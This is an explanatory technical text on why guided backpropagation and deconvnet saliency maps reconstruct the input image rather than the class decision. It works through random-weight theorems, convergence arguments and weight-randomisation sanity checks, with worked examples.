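Write y for one patch of the image and w for one filter, each as a list of p numbers. The filter's response is the dot product w·y, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. A weight V connects this response to the chosen logit. In the guided backward pass, the filter stamps a copy of itself onto the patch, scaled by V. It does so only if w·y is positive, because of the forward mask, and only if V is positive, because of the backward ReLU. The patch receives the sum over all N filters:

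G = Σ max(V, 0) · 1(w·y > 0) · w

This sum is easiest to work out for patches of only two pixels, where every filter is an arrow on a flat page. Random filters point in all directions, so we can represent them by twelve arrows of equal length, pointing to the hours on a clock face. If the patch points to 12, the forward mask keeps the arrows that point at least partly upwards, which are those at 10, 11, 12, 1 and 2. When we add them, the leftward parts of 10 and 11 cancel the rightward parts of 2 and 1, leaving an arrow that points to 12 and is 3.7 times as long as one of the original arrows. If the patch pointed to 5, the mask would keep the arrows at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and their sum would point to 5.

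The calculation for normally distributed weights follows the same pattern. The part of w that lies along y averages c/√(2π), or about 0.4c, if filters pointing the other way count as zero. All other parts of w average zero, because the mask has no bearing on them. The coefficient max(V, 0) also averages c/√(2π) and is independent of w. With many filters, the sum is therefore close to

G ≈ N · c²/(2π) · y/‖y‖

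where ‖y‖ is the length of the patch, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The backward pass puts each of these sums back where its patch came from, and together they form a picture of the input.

The choice of class affects only the numbers V. After the backward ReLU, their average is the same for every class, so the result does not depend on the class.

### A copy with equalised contrast

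Nie and colleagues state the theorem as "guided map ≈ x", where x is the image. But the formula above contains y/‖y‖ rather than y, so every patch comes back with the same length, however faint or bold it was. For example, the patches (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both come back as (0.6, 0.8), up to a common factor. The theorem therefore holds as stated only if all patches have about the same length.

A row of six pixels shows the effect on a picture. The filters cover two pixels and move one pixel at a time, and the second line gives the average of the returned patches at each pixel:

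```
image:     1     1     1     10    10    10
returned:  0.71  0.71  0.40  0.85  0.71  0.71
```

The dark area and the light area come back equally bright, and the only remaining change is at the edge between them. Random filters are therefore enough to produce something like a line drawing. This fits Mahendran and Vedaldi's comparison with Fourier phase, which preserves the positions of edges but not their strengths. Many networks first subtract the average colour from every photograph, in which case the dark area would come back negative and the light area positive, but still with equal strength.

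The proof of this theorem has been corrected once. Leon Sixt, who later published a rival analysis, pointed out the error, according to the acknowledgements in a corrected version of the paper.

An older result shows how the contrast could be recovered. Arora, Liang and Ma (2015), in *Why are deep nets reversible*, generated a layer from the hidden activations above it using the transposed weights, and proved that the ordinary forward pass then recovers those activations. Their proof also assumes that the weights behave like random numbers, which they tested on real networks including AlexNet. In their model, each filter contributes to the layer below in proportion to its activation. If we weight each filter in the sum above by its activation, the average becomes (c²/2) · y, with the patch at its true length. A guided map that starts from a logit lacks the activation strengths, because the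 forward mask records only whether each unit was active.

### Why the gradient and the deconvnet give noise

Changing either condition in the sum destroys the picture:

| Method | Coefficient | Filters in the sum | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | V, positive or negative | Active ones | Zero |
| Deconvnet | max(V, 0) | All | Zero |
| Guided backpropagation | max(V, 0) | Active ones | Along the patch |

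For the gradient, the active filters still align with the input patch on average, but half of them have negative coefficients and cancel the rest. For the deconvnet, the coefficients are all positive, but the filters point in every direction and cancel out. Only random fluctuations remain in both cases, and Nie and colleagues prove that the two maps then behave like normally distributed noise.

The noise in the gradient map is accurate for this network, because a logit with random weights does depend on the pixels in a random pattern. Guided backpropagation produces a recognisable cat even though the network has not been trained to recognise cats. The theorem assumes random weights, so it should not be taken as an explanation of the speckle in trained networks. Kim and colleagues complained in 2019 that nobody had rigorously verified the usual explanations for that speckle, namely saturation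 and abrupt changes in the derivative.

Max pooling lets the deconvnet produce pictures that resemble the input, because the switches act much like a forward mask. Nie and colleagues' argument treats the unit selected by pooling and an active unit as almost the same thing, which is a rather loose approximation. In a 2×2 region, a random filter is active at each position half the time. If the four positions were independent, all of them would be inactive one time in sixteen, and pooling would then select an inactive unit. This happens more often in practice because neighbouring patches overlap. On average two of the four units are active, and pooling selects only one, so it also blocks about half of the active units.

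Nie and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of mismatch. They conclude that the deconvnet can never recover the image perfectly, however many filters the network has, and suggest that this causes the odd texture in its pictures. Another possible reason is that a filter that wins at one position fits the patch there better than the patches next to it, so the average of the winning filters leans away from those neighbours and exaggerates small local differences.

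### Small filters

The theorem requires many filters, so that the random parts average out. Keeping the error below ε takes roughly p/ε² filters, where p is the number of weights in each filter, ignoring some slowly growing factors. A 3×3 filter on a colour image has p = 27, so an error of 0.1 requires about 27/0.01 = 2,700 filters. Nie and colleagues give an upper limit on the order of a thousand. In a fully connected layer, each hidden unit has a weight for every one of the 150,528 values in a 224×224 colour photograph, so the same formula gives about 15 million units.

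They tested this on a photograph of a tabby cat. The random convolutional network had 256 filters of size 7×7×3 with a stride of 2. Its guided backpropagation map showed the cat, while the deconvnet and gradient maps were noise. In a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three maps were noise. Adding max pooling to the convolutional network improved the deconvnet map but hardly changed the other two.

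They then varied the size of both networks. They had to shrink the photograph to 64×64 for the fully connected network to keep the computation manageable. Even with 70,000 hidden units, this network produced a worse guided map than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

This supports the claim that small, local filters matter, but the p/ε² formula doesn't predict it. The large fully connected network has 70,000 units for 12,288 input values, or 5.7 units per value. The convolutional network has 64 filters of 147 weights each, or 0.4 filters per weight. The fully connected network should therefore have done better under the formula. It probably didn't because the convolutional network's patches overlap. With 7×7 filters and a stride of 2, each pixel lies in about twelve patches, each with its own random coefficients, so their errors partly cancel when the backward pass adds them up. A fully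 connected layer treats the whole image as a single patch, so it has no overlapping patches to average over.

### Deeper and trained networks

In a deep network, the signal propagated back to the first convolutional layer has already passed through many others. Nie and colleagues argue that this makes little difference with random weights, because each entry of the signal is a sum of many nearly independent terms and so should behave like a normal draw with mean zero, as V did in the one-layer network. Their pictures from a randomly initialised VGG-16 agree with this. Guided backpropagation and the deconvnet both reproduced the fine detail of the cat, while the gradient produced noise.

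This result relies on an approximation that ignores each unit's own influence on whether the units above it are active. That influence is small for any one unit, but it always works in the same direction. By the one-layer argument, active filters with non-negative coefficients add up to a vector that points along their input. In a higher layer, that input is the activations of the layer below, so the guided signal should lean towards the activations at every layer, not just towards the image at the pixels. This helps recover the image, since strongly active filters then tend to get larger coefficients. But it also means that the signal depends on the photograph, which the approximation assumes it does not.

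Trained weights are harder to analyse because they occupy only part of the space of possible patches, so the guided map recovers the input only partially. Suppose that training has left only filters pointing between 11 and 1 on the clock face. A patch that points to 6 activates none of them and leaves no trace in the guided map. Nie and colleagues call such regions "dead zones". First-layer filters mostly detect edges, so flat patches tend to disappear there, and each later layer removes more. A patch that points to 2 activates the filters, but their sum points to about 12, so the result is closer to the filters' typical pattern than to the patch itself.

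This filtering would produce the same result for every class if it were complete before the signal from the chosen class had any effect. To argue that this happens, Nie and colleagues start with the first fully connected layer of VGG-16. They compared the weights of two randomly picked units in that layer and found that the histograms were nearly the same. They infer that both units have almost the same guided map, F(x). A logit's guided map is a sum of such maps with non-negative coefficients. If all the maps are F(x), the sum is a multiple of F(x), and the class affects only its brightness.

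Similar weight histograms can't be what makes the guided maps alike. Shuffling a unit's weights leaves its histogram unchanged but connects the unit to different features. In a random network, all units have nearly the same histogram, yet their gradients are unrelated.

Their experiments with partly trained networks are better evidence for the same conclusion. In one series, they loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a certain layer and left the rest random. As the number of trained convolutional layers grew, more of the background disappeared from the guided map. Once the trained weights reached the last group of convolutional layers, adding trained weights for the fully connected layers, which turn features into classes, made almost no difference to the map.

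In the other series, all the weights were trained except in one layer:

| Layer with random weights | Guided map |
|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | Blurry |
| First layer of the third convolutional group | Clean, with much of the background |
| First layer of the fifth convolutional group | Clean, without the background |

Random layers did more damage the lower they were in the network. Nie and colleagues also compared guided maps with the output of a simple edge detector that subtracts each pixel's left-hand neighbour. The two looked similar at first glance, but the edge detector marked edges everywhere, while the guided maps of trained networks left out some of the background. Results on ResNet-50 were broadly the same as on VGG-16, apart from a grid-like texture that Nie and colleagues tentatively attributed to the residual connections.

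In both a random and a trained VGG-16, swapping the class on 10,000 photographs changed the gradient maps much more than the deconvnet and guided backpropagation maps. In the trained network, the deconvnet maps changed slightly more than the guided ones. These results support the prediction that deconvnet and guided backpropagation maps do not depend on the class, and the swap is a fairly direct test of it.

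The altered panda image that VGG-16 classified as a busby is weaker evidence. Nie and colleagues took the change in its gradient map to show that the gradient depends on the class, while guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network reconstruct the image. But Smilkov and colleagues had seen derivatives change a lot without any change in the classification, so instability may explain some of the difference. A random alteration of the same size that left the classification as "panda" would have shown how much of the change came from instability.

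### Why different classes converge

Sixt's own analysis, published with Granz and Landgraf in 2019, starts from the chain of layers rather than from a single one. Take a backward pass in which every layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. The matrix below is an example, with two quite different starting signals:

```
matrix:   2  1
          1  2

signal A:  (1, 0)  →  (2, 1)  →  (5, 4)  →  (14, 13)
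signal B:  (0, 1)  →  (1, 2)  →  (4, 5)  →  (13, 14)
```

After three layers, the two signals point in almost the same direction. Every entry of the new signal is a mixture of all the old entries, and because nothing is subtracted, the mixtures become more and more alike. Sixt and colleagues prove that the product of a chain of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank one as the chain grows. The matrices can differ from each other, but the result fails in degenerate cases, such as when every matrix leaves the signal unchanged.

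A rank-one matrix turns every input into a multiple of the same pattern. If a backward pass has this property, choosing a different class can change only the brightness of the map.

The theorem covers the z⁺ rule, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that uses only the positive weights, because for a given photograph this rule multiplies the signal by a fixed non-negative matrix at every layer. It does not cover guided backpropagation or the deconvnet. Their matrices contain negative weights, and which entries the backward ReLU sets to zero depends on the signal itself, so the backward pass is not a product of fixed matrices. For these two methods, Sixt and colleagues measured the convergence instead of proving it, by tracking the cosine similarity between signals and by comparing the finished maps for different classes. Cosine similarity is 1 if two signals point in the same direction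 and 0 if they are at right angles. They conclude that negative values in the backward signal are crucial. Of the modified backward passes they examined, only DeepLIFT, which keeps track of negative contributions, avoided convergence.

For random weights, it is possible to calculate how fast the backward ReLU brings two classes together. Start with two unrelated signals, so that their cosine similarity is 0. Deleting the negative entries of both leaves two lists of non-negative numbers, and these can no longer be unrelated in direction. Their similarity is 1/π, or 0.32. Multiplying by a wide layer of random weights preserves the similarity, and the next ReLU raises it again. In general, a similarity of ρ before the ReLU becomes

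[√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)] / π

after it. Repeating the step gives:

| Backward ReLUs passed | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.92 |

VGG-16 has fifteen ReLU layers. The gradient passes no backward ReLU, so for it the similarity stays at 0 however deep the network is.

The calculation describes the deconvnet without pooling. The forward mask in guided backpropagation is the same for both classes and pulls both signals towards the same activations, so it probably makes them converge faster. The result also shows that a map can be insensitive to the class without resembling the input. In a random network without pooling, a deconvnet map looks like noise, not the photograph, but if the network is deep enough, the noise is nearly the same for every class.

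None of this is a proof for trained networks, whose weights are not independent of each other. The evidence for those networks comes from the class swaps described in the previous section, and it is consistent enough that surveys now report the result as settled. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) says that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation produce fairly high-resolution maps but are "not class discriminative", meaning that they can't pick out the right object in a picture containing several classes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (July 2026) presents a related finding, that the guided map hardly depends on the network's weights, as an experimental result and not a theorem.

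### Alignment without random weights

In 2025, Zheng and colleagues proposed an account meant to cover trained networks as well. They group guided backpropagation with Rectified Gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation and the related deep Taylor decomposition, and argue that all four follow what they call a negative filtering rule. Under this rule, the backward pass combines only the weights of active units and filters out negative signals. At each layer, the combination aligns with that layer's input, and this alignment continues through the layers down to the pixels.

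In a layer without biases, a filter w is active on an input y when w·y > 0. A sum of active filters with positive coefficients therefore also has a positive dot product with y. This basic step doesn't require normally distributed weights or a large number of filters.

The same reasoning works for a whole network without biases. At any layer, we can multiply each entry of the guided signal by the activation of the same unit and add up the products.

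1. Passing the signal down through the transposed weights leaves this total unchanged. For each active unit, the weights multiplied by the activations below give exactly the unit's own activation.
2. Max pooling leaves the total unchanged too, because the signal goes to the position that held the pooled value.
3. The backward ReLU deletes the negative entries of the signal. Activations are never negative, so the deleted products were zero or less, and the total can only rise.

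The dot product of the guided backpropagation map with the image is at least as large as the score from which the backward pass started. For the gradient, which keeps negative signals, the dot product exactly equals the score. Each negative signal that guided backpropagation deletes can increase the dot product, and so move the map towards agreement with the image.

The three-unit network from the section on guided backpropagation has the pixels (1, 2) and no biases. Its first output gives the hidden units A, B and C the weights 2, 1 and −1. A second output with the weights 1, 1 and −3 produces these maps:

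| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 5 | 0 |
| Gradient | (3, 1) | (4, −2) |
| Gradient · image | 5 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity of gradient and image | 0.71 | 0 |
| Guided map | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Guided map · image | 6 | 3 |
| Cosine similarity of guided map and image | 0.95 | 0.95 |

For the second output, the contributions of A and C cancel, and the score is zero. The gradient is perpendicular to the image, but the guided map still points in almost the same direction as the image, as it does for the first output.

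A positive dot product is a weak guarantee of resemblance, since half of all possible maps have one. How closely a guided map resembles the image depends on how many filters were active and how evenly they surround the patch, which the 2018 analysis addressed by assuming random weights. Biases weaken the guarantee further, because a positive bias can activate a filter that points away from the patch. A negative bias raises the match needed to activate a filter.

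A unit's activation is larger when its filter fits the input better. The alignment account, unlike the random-weight theorem, therefore implies that a guided map started from a layer's strongest activations should resemble the image more than one started from its weakest. Zheng and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 and found the difference in the lower layers but not in the higher ones. Repeated alignment can also explain why the difference disappears, because a signal that has passed down through many layers lines up with the image wherever it began. The result in the lower layers supports the account, which made a definite prediction there. The result in the higher layers is weaker support, because convergence of the kind that Sixt and colleagues measured would also remove the difference.

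### Does the deconvnet follow the same rule?

The negative filtering rule doesn't strictly apply to the deconvnet, because the rule involves only the weights of active units and the deconvnet has no forward mask. The deconvnet also isn't among the four methods Zheng and colleagues list.

The three-unit network shows the consequence. Unit B is inactive, so its weight in the score has no effect on the score. If that weight rises from 1 to 5, the first output remains 5 and the guided map remains (2, 2). But the deconvnet lets the signal through B, and its map becomes

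2 × (1, 1) + 5 × (0, −1) = (2, −3)

The dot product of this map with the image is 2 − 6 = −4, so the map points partly away from the input.

Max pooling brings the deconvnet closer to the rule by directing the signal mostly to active units. But VGG-16 pools after only five of its thirteen convolutional layers, and after the other eight the signal can still pass through inactive units. The deconvnet's pictures from a random VGG-16 were still recognisable, so pooling after five layers is evidently enough to make the image visible, though it doesn't extend the algebraic guarantee to the deconvnet.

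### What the maps have to do with the decision

Nie and colleagues concluded that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet are in principle "unrelated to the decision-making of neural networks". Zheng and colleagues interpret the pictures' resemblance to the input differently, arguing that the map reflects the input information the network uses to decide, because only active units take part.

In a trained network, the guided map carries some information about what the network has learned to detect, even if it carries almost none about the class under examination, so "unrelated" is too strong. In Nie and colleagues' own experiments, the background disappeared from the map only after the convolutional layers had been trained to tell classes apart. A different set of trained filters would let different patches through. The theorem for random weights can't settle this, because a random network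 makes no meaningful decisions to explain.

Zheng and colleagues' reading goes too far in the other direction. A patch can activate many units without affecting the score. The pair of hidden units with weights of 100 and −100, for example, had no effect on the score but dominated the guided map. The map also omits inputs that the network uses but that act only by weakening a unit, as in the DeepLIFT example.

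The guided map shows input that reached the upper layers through active units and has at least one supporting route to the chosen output. It doesn't show which of that input the network relied on. The map may help someone check whether an image detail survived the early layers, but they can't use it to determine whether the detail counted for the chosen class, against it, or not at all, because the backward pass removes the signs that would distinguish these cases.

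A method can produce a clear picture without discarding the negative signals. Satkiewicz and colleagues, whose method softens the forward mask and keeps signals of both signs, also used their backward signal to change photographs step by step towards a chosen class. After ten steps towards "ostrich", randomly chosen ImageNet photographs without any ostriches showed ostrich-like necks, eyes and beaks. The same number of steps along the ordinary gradient produced mostly noise. The comparison with guided backpropagation is indirect, because they recomputed the signal after each step, so the masks changed along with the image, whereas a single guided map uses one fixed set of masks. But the ostrich features were not in the original photographs, so the backward pass was not merely copying its input.

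## Tests that randomise the network's weights or labels

If a guided map mostly reflects the input image, it should look much the same after the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a set of tests. In one case, they used a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their hands. They made two guided backpropagation maps of the same hand, one from the trained network and one from a network of the same design with random weights. The maps were virtually indistinguishable. The random network had not been trained, so the map could not have been showing what the trained network had learned about bones.

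### Three ways to destroy what a network learned

Adebayo and colleagues used three procedures:

- **Cumulative randomisation.** They replaced the weights of the top layer with random numbers and made a new map. Then they randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no trained weights were left.
- **Independent randomisation.** They randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained, which shows which layers a map depends on.
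- **Shuffled labels.** They assigned the training labels at random and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images it did no better than chance. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

| Network | Images | What they randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, a deep convolutional network | ImageNet | Weights, in 17 stages |
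| Small convolutional network | MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Weights, labels |
| Network with only fully connected layers | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Weights, labels |
| Inception v4 | Hand X-rays | All weights at once |

The random weights came from a normal distribution with the extremes cut off. A uniform distribution gave the same results.

They compared the maps before and after using rank correlation, computed both with and without the signs of the pixel values. For ImageNet they also used SSIM and a measure that summarises the edge directions in each 16×16-pixel cell of a map and correlates the two maps' summaries. To check that high scores indicated similarity, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with pure noise, and every measure averaged within 0.002 of zero.

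### Guided backpropagation beside the gradient and Grad-CAM

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially as the weights became random. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Grad-CAM's coarse heat map by the guided backpropagation map, so all its fine detail comes from guided backpropagation.

Sixt and colleagues found a bug in the 2018 code that kept the guided maps identical even when the early layers were random, so the published figures overstated the failure. When they repeated the test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the guided maps stayed identical after they randomised the last layer, and were still very similar (SSIM close to 1) after they had randomised some of the convolutional layers. The deconvnet also failed the test.

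The guided backpropagation map hardly depends on the network's upper layers, but it does depend on the model. Nie and colleagues had already found that randomising VGG-16's first convolutional layer blurs the map, and that trained convolutional layers remove much of the background. The 2018 abstract's description of some methods as "independent both of the model and of the data generating process" is therefore too strong for guided backpropagation.

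Those layers turn features into a decision. A logit is a weighted sum of features, so randomising only the last layer is much like replacing a real class with a made-up one. This part of the test therefore repeats the class swaps described earlier, and it fails for the same reason.

The evidence from shuffled labels is weaker. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation among the methods that the 2018 study found to be independent of the training data. But the label test used only digits and clothing on plain backgrounds. A network must use the strokes of a digit to memorise a wrong label, just as it must to learn the right one, so accurate maps for the two networks could both mark the digit.

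### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector uses no network, so randomising weights or labels does not change its output. Adebayo and colleagues found that edge detectors produced images strikingly similar to some saliency maps, and that a photograph multiplied by its own edges looked much like a guided map. They warned of confirmation bias, because someone who sees the outline of a bird in the map of a bird photograph will easily mistake the outline for the reason behind the network's prediction.

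They also analysed a very small network that behaves like an edge detector without any training. It has a single filter, followed by a ReLU, and its output is the sum of everything that comes out of the ReLU. Here is a one-dimensional version with the filter (2, −1):

```
pixels:      1   1   1   1   5   5   5   5
responses:     1   1   1  -3   5   5   5
gradient:    2   1   1  -1   2   1   1  -1
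```

In a flat area, every filter position has the same response, so the forward mask is the same everywhere and each pixel gets the same derivative. That derivative is 1 in the dark area and 1 in the bright area. At the edge between them, one response is negative, the mask blocks it, and the two neighbouring pixels get −1 and 2. (The first and last pixels also differ, because only one filter position reaches them.)

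The map in this example is the ordinary gradient. Guided backpropagation gives the same map, because every ReLU receives a signal of 1 and there are no negative values to remove. Edges can therefore appear in a map without the backward ReLU, and the comparison is a criticism of both methods. In a deeper random network, guided backpropagation keeps the edges that the gradient loses.

### Signs, scaling and noise

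Several later researchers argued that the scores in these tests depend on how the maps are processed before the comparison. For example, taking the absolute value first makes the opposite maps (3, −1) and (−3, 1) identical. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) recount in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph, failed the test when the signs were removed and passed when they were kept.

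Sixt and colleagues displayed signed maps and found that guided backpropagation still failed the test, because its maps stayed the same when they randomised the last layer.

The original tests also rescaled each map using its lowest and highest values, so a single extreme pixel could change the whole map. Binder and colleagues instead divided by the typical size of the values, which is less sensitive to extremes. Guided backpropagation still scored worse than the gradient.

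Their objection about noise is more serious. One of the two factors in SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two maps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C₂ is a small constant. For identical maps this equals 1. For unrelated maps the covariance is zero, and with variances of 0.05 and the usual constant of 0.0009 the factor drops to about 0.009. A method that ignored the network and printed fresh random numbers each time would therefore get an almost perfect score.

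Noise also makes methods that do use the network appear more sensitive to its weights. Suppose a method's maps before and after randomisation have a correlation of 0.9. Adding independent noise to each map, with the same variance as the map, cuts the correlation to 0.45, although the method is no more sensitive to the weights. Adebayo and colleagues' comparison with pure noise showed that a high similarity score is meaningful, but it could not show this for a low score.

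Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, measured how much this matters. Their Smooth test averages each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, before comparing them. With this averaging, the gradient and SmoothGrad scored worse, and guided backpropagation's score barely changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for roughly a tenth of the gap.

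The gradient map of a random network is accurate for that network, so it ought to look different from a trained network's map. The noise objection is a good reason not to treat the gradient's low similarity as a sign of quality, but it doesn't explain why the guided maps stay so similar.

### Dependence on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attributed the similarity between maps from random and trained networks to the images. An MNIST image contains only one digit, so both maps could correctly highlight it, and their similarity would not show whether the method works. ImageNet photographs often have a single centred object, so they may cause the same problem.

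In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which images the researchers use for the maps. Yona and Greenfeld therefore define the effect of training on the map of an image x as an average over tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

Here S is the saliency map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability that an image like x came from task t. The 2018 tests used only natural tasks. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial ones in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture:

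- In one task, half of the digits had their bottom half deleted, and the network had to tell which ones. Its guided map of an intact digit differed clearly from a random network's map.
- In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Each network's maps highlighted the object it had learned to name.
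- For the third, they put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon. Only one of the two determined the label. A ResNet-18 fine-tuned on such pairs reached an accuracy of about 77%. Its maps highlighted the espresso, while those of a random ResNet-18, and of one trained on ordinary ImageNet, highlighted both pictures.

The gradient and guided backpropagation both passed all of these tests. This is good evidence against the claim that guided maps do not depend on training at all, although the evidence is example pictures without similarity scores.

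It doesn't contradict the finding about the upper layers. These networks had learned different tasks, so their convolutional filters could differ too. If a filter no longer responds to baboons, it leaves no baboon in the guided map. To test the upper layers, Yona and Greenfeld would have needed a network that recognises both the espresso and the baboon, and maps for each class. Their labels came only from the first group of pictures, so the network trained on them had no baboon class.

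A requirement averaged over tasks is also easy to satisfy, because the map only has to change on one task, while a user usually cares about a particular one. If trained and random networks give the same map of an ordinary photograph, the user learns nothing about the training from that map, even if the maps match because the photograph was too simple. Yona and Greenfeld themselves suggest that the requirement may be too weak to separate useful methods from useless ones.

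Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024), in *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, tested explanations that come with an estimate of their own uncertainty. Guided backpropagation combined with ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks, also consistently passed both the weight and the label test on CIFAR-10 and a table of house prices. This result may not hold for guided backpropagation on a single network. Separately trained networks have different lower filters, and their disagreement could change with training even where a single network's map hardly does.

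### What survives below random layers

Binder and colleagues' other main argument is that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when only the top of a network is random. They write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower part and g is the randomised upper part. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, g can't respond to it either, whatever its weights are. A faithful map gives that pixel a value near zero both before and after randomisation, and these shared near-zero values make the two maps more similar.

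They also show that strong activations tend to stay important. Suppose two groups have the same number of activations, every activation in one is at least ten times as large as any in the other, and random weights connect both groups to a unit above. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group contributes more is at most 3%. This limit rises to 25% when there are a hundred times as many weak activations as strong ones.

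In an experiment on VGG-16, the layers up to layer 12 kept their trained weights and the rest were randomised. Layer-wise relevance propagation still marked the outline of a fish and the features of a face, and still ignored the lake and the grass.

These arguments show that nobody should expect zero similarity, and they make it hard to say how much is too much. They explain less about guided backpropagation than they seem to. A strong activation remains influential under random weights, but it is as likely to lower the output as to raise it. A signed map can show this change, but guided backpropagation deletes the negative signals, so much of the change never reaches the pixels. Binder and colleagues themselves note that the mismatch between the test and a faithful map is worst when researchers discard the signs.

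Residual connections raise a separate problem for randomising one layer at a time. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits still correlated strongly with their old values, because most of the information bypassed the layer. A map that stays the same in this case is accurate. This doesn't affect the results of the 2018 study, whose networks had no residual connections, but it does affect anyone who repeats the test on a ResNet.

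### Two rankings that disagree

Binder and colleagues started from a conflict between two kinds of test. They ranked methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three networks, first by randomising weights and then by blurring the regions that each map marked as most important. Guided backpropagation did much worse than the gradient in the first test but substantially better in the second, where blurring the regions it marked made the network's confidence fall faster.

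They attribute the conflict to the flaws in the randomisation test. They also point out that removing pixels tests the trained network that people use, whereas the randomisation test involves partly random networks that nobody would deploy. This is a fair point about relevance, but the two results can both be correct without either test being flawed.

Blurring the object in a photograph usually lowers the network's score for the object's class, so a map that outlines the object will do well in such a test even if a random network would produce the same map. Measuring how much of guided backpropagation's success depends on the network would require comparing it with a map made without one, such as an edge detector's. Binder and colleagues compared guided backpropagation only with gradient methods and variants of layer-wise relevance propagation.

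They don't dispute that a good map should depend on the weights. They recommend using the similarity score only to test whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

### A test based on complexity

Hedström and colleagues proposed a second revision, the Efficient test, which avoids comparing two maps pixel by pixel. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

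score = [ξ(ê) − ξ(e)] / ξ(e)

where e is the map from the trained network, ê is the map from the random one, and ξ is the entropy of the map's histogram. The entropy is low when most pixels have similar values and high when the values are spread out. The idea is that a random network's output carries less information, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered.

This test reversed the original ranking and put guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad. But a histogram records how many pixels have each value, not where they are. If a map changes from (3, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 3), every pixel is different but the histogram is the same, so the score is zero. The gradient map of a trained network is already speckled, so randomisation can rearrange it completely without making it much more complex. The guided map starts out clean, so its complexity can rise more. The reversal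 may therefore reflect how clean the maps were to begin with more than how much they depend on the weights.

Hedström and colleagues also checked the tests themselves. A reliable test should give stable results after a minor disturbance to the images or weights, and different results after a severe one. They combined these properties into a score with a maximum of 1. For the set of methods that included both the gradient and guided backpropagation, the scores were:

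| Network and images | Original test | Smooth test | Efficient test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.637 | 0.688 | 0.630 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.673 | 0.678 | 0.646 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.539 | 0.555 | 0.653 |
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 0.617 | 0.643 | 0.677 |

The Efficient test was the most reliable on LeNet, a small early convolutional network, but slightly less reliable than the original on both ImageNet networks. The ImageNet differences are about the same size as the variation between runs, or smaller, so they give no strong reason to prefer the new ranking.

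The explanations from all ten methods in the study changed to some degree, and Hedström and colleagues conclude that all ten methods, including guided backpropagation, pass the yes-or-no test. The apparent contradiction with the 2018 verdict is mostly a disagreement about how much change a method must show to pass. Requiring any change at all is a very easy standard to meet when every trained weight has been lost. An edge detector would fail because it doesn't use the network, but almost any method that does would pass.

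### What a failure or a pass can prove

A doctor might conclude from a guided map of a hand that the network estimates age from the ends of the finger bones. If a random network produces the same map, the map is no more evidence for this claim than for the same claim about the random network. The trained network may well use those bones, but the doctor needs other evidence for it.

The implications of a failed test depend on which layers were randomised. A map that doesn't depend on the upper layers can't support a claim about why the network chose one class over another, though it may still support a claim about which details the lower layers detect. Sixt and colleagues suggest that this can be enough in some applications, such as brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local features predict the disease and the image contains no competing evidence. But researchers have to know already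 that the disease meets these conditions, because the map can't establish that.

In 2025, Zheng and colleagues accepted the insensitivity but disputed that it was a defect. They interpreted the map as a record of input information. On that interpretation, the map implies nothing about the network's decision that a randomisation test could refute, but it also no longer explains the decision.

The 2026 taxonomy *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces failed sanity checks, among other common problems, to the assumptions built into each method. It argues that an attribution has meaning only relative to those assumptions, and that researchers should report them along with the map. For guided backpropagation, the assumption is that negative signals don't matter. Seen this way, the 2018 result follows from a rule that users can look up, and they can decide whether that rule suits their question.

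Passing the test does little to show that a method explains the network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. SmoothGrad passes, although its map of a random network still looks like the output of a noisy edge detector. It would be easy to design a method that passes perfectly but explains nothing. The method could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and print the output as a map, so that any change to the weights would change every pixel.

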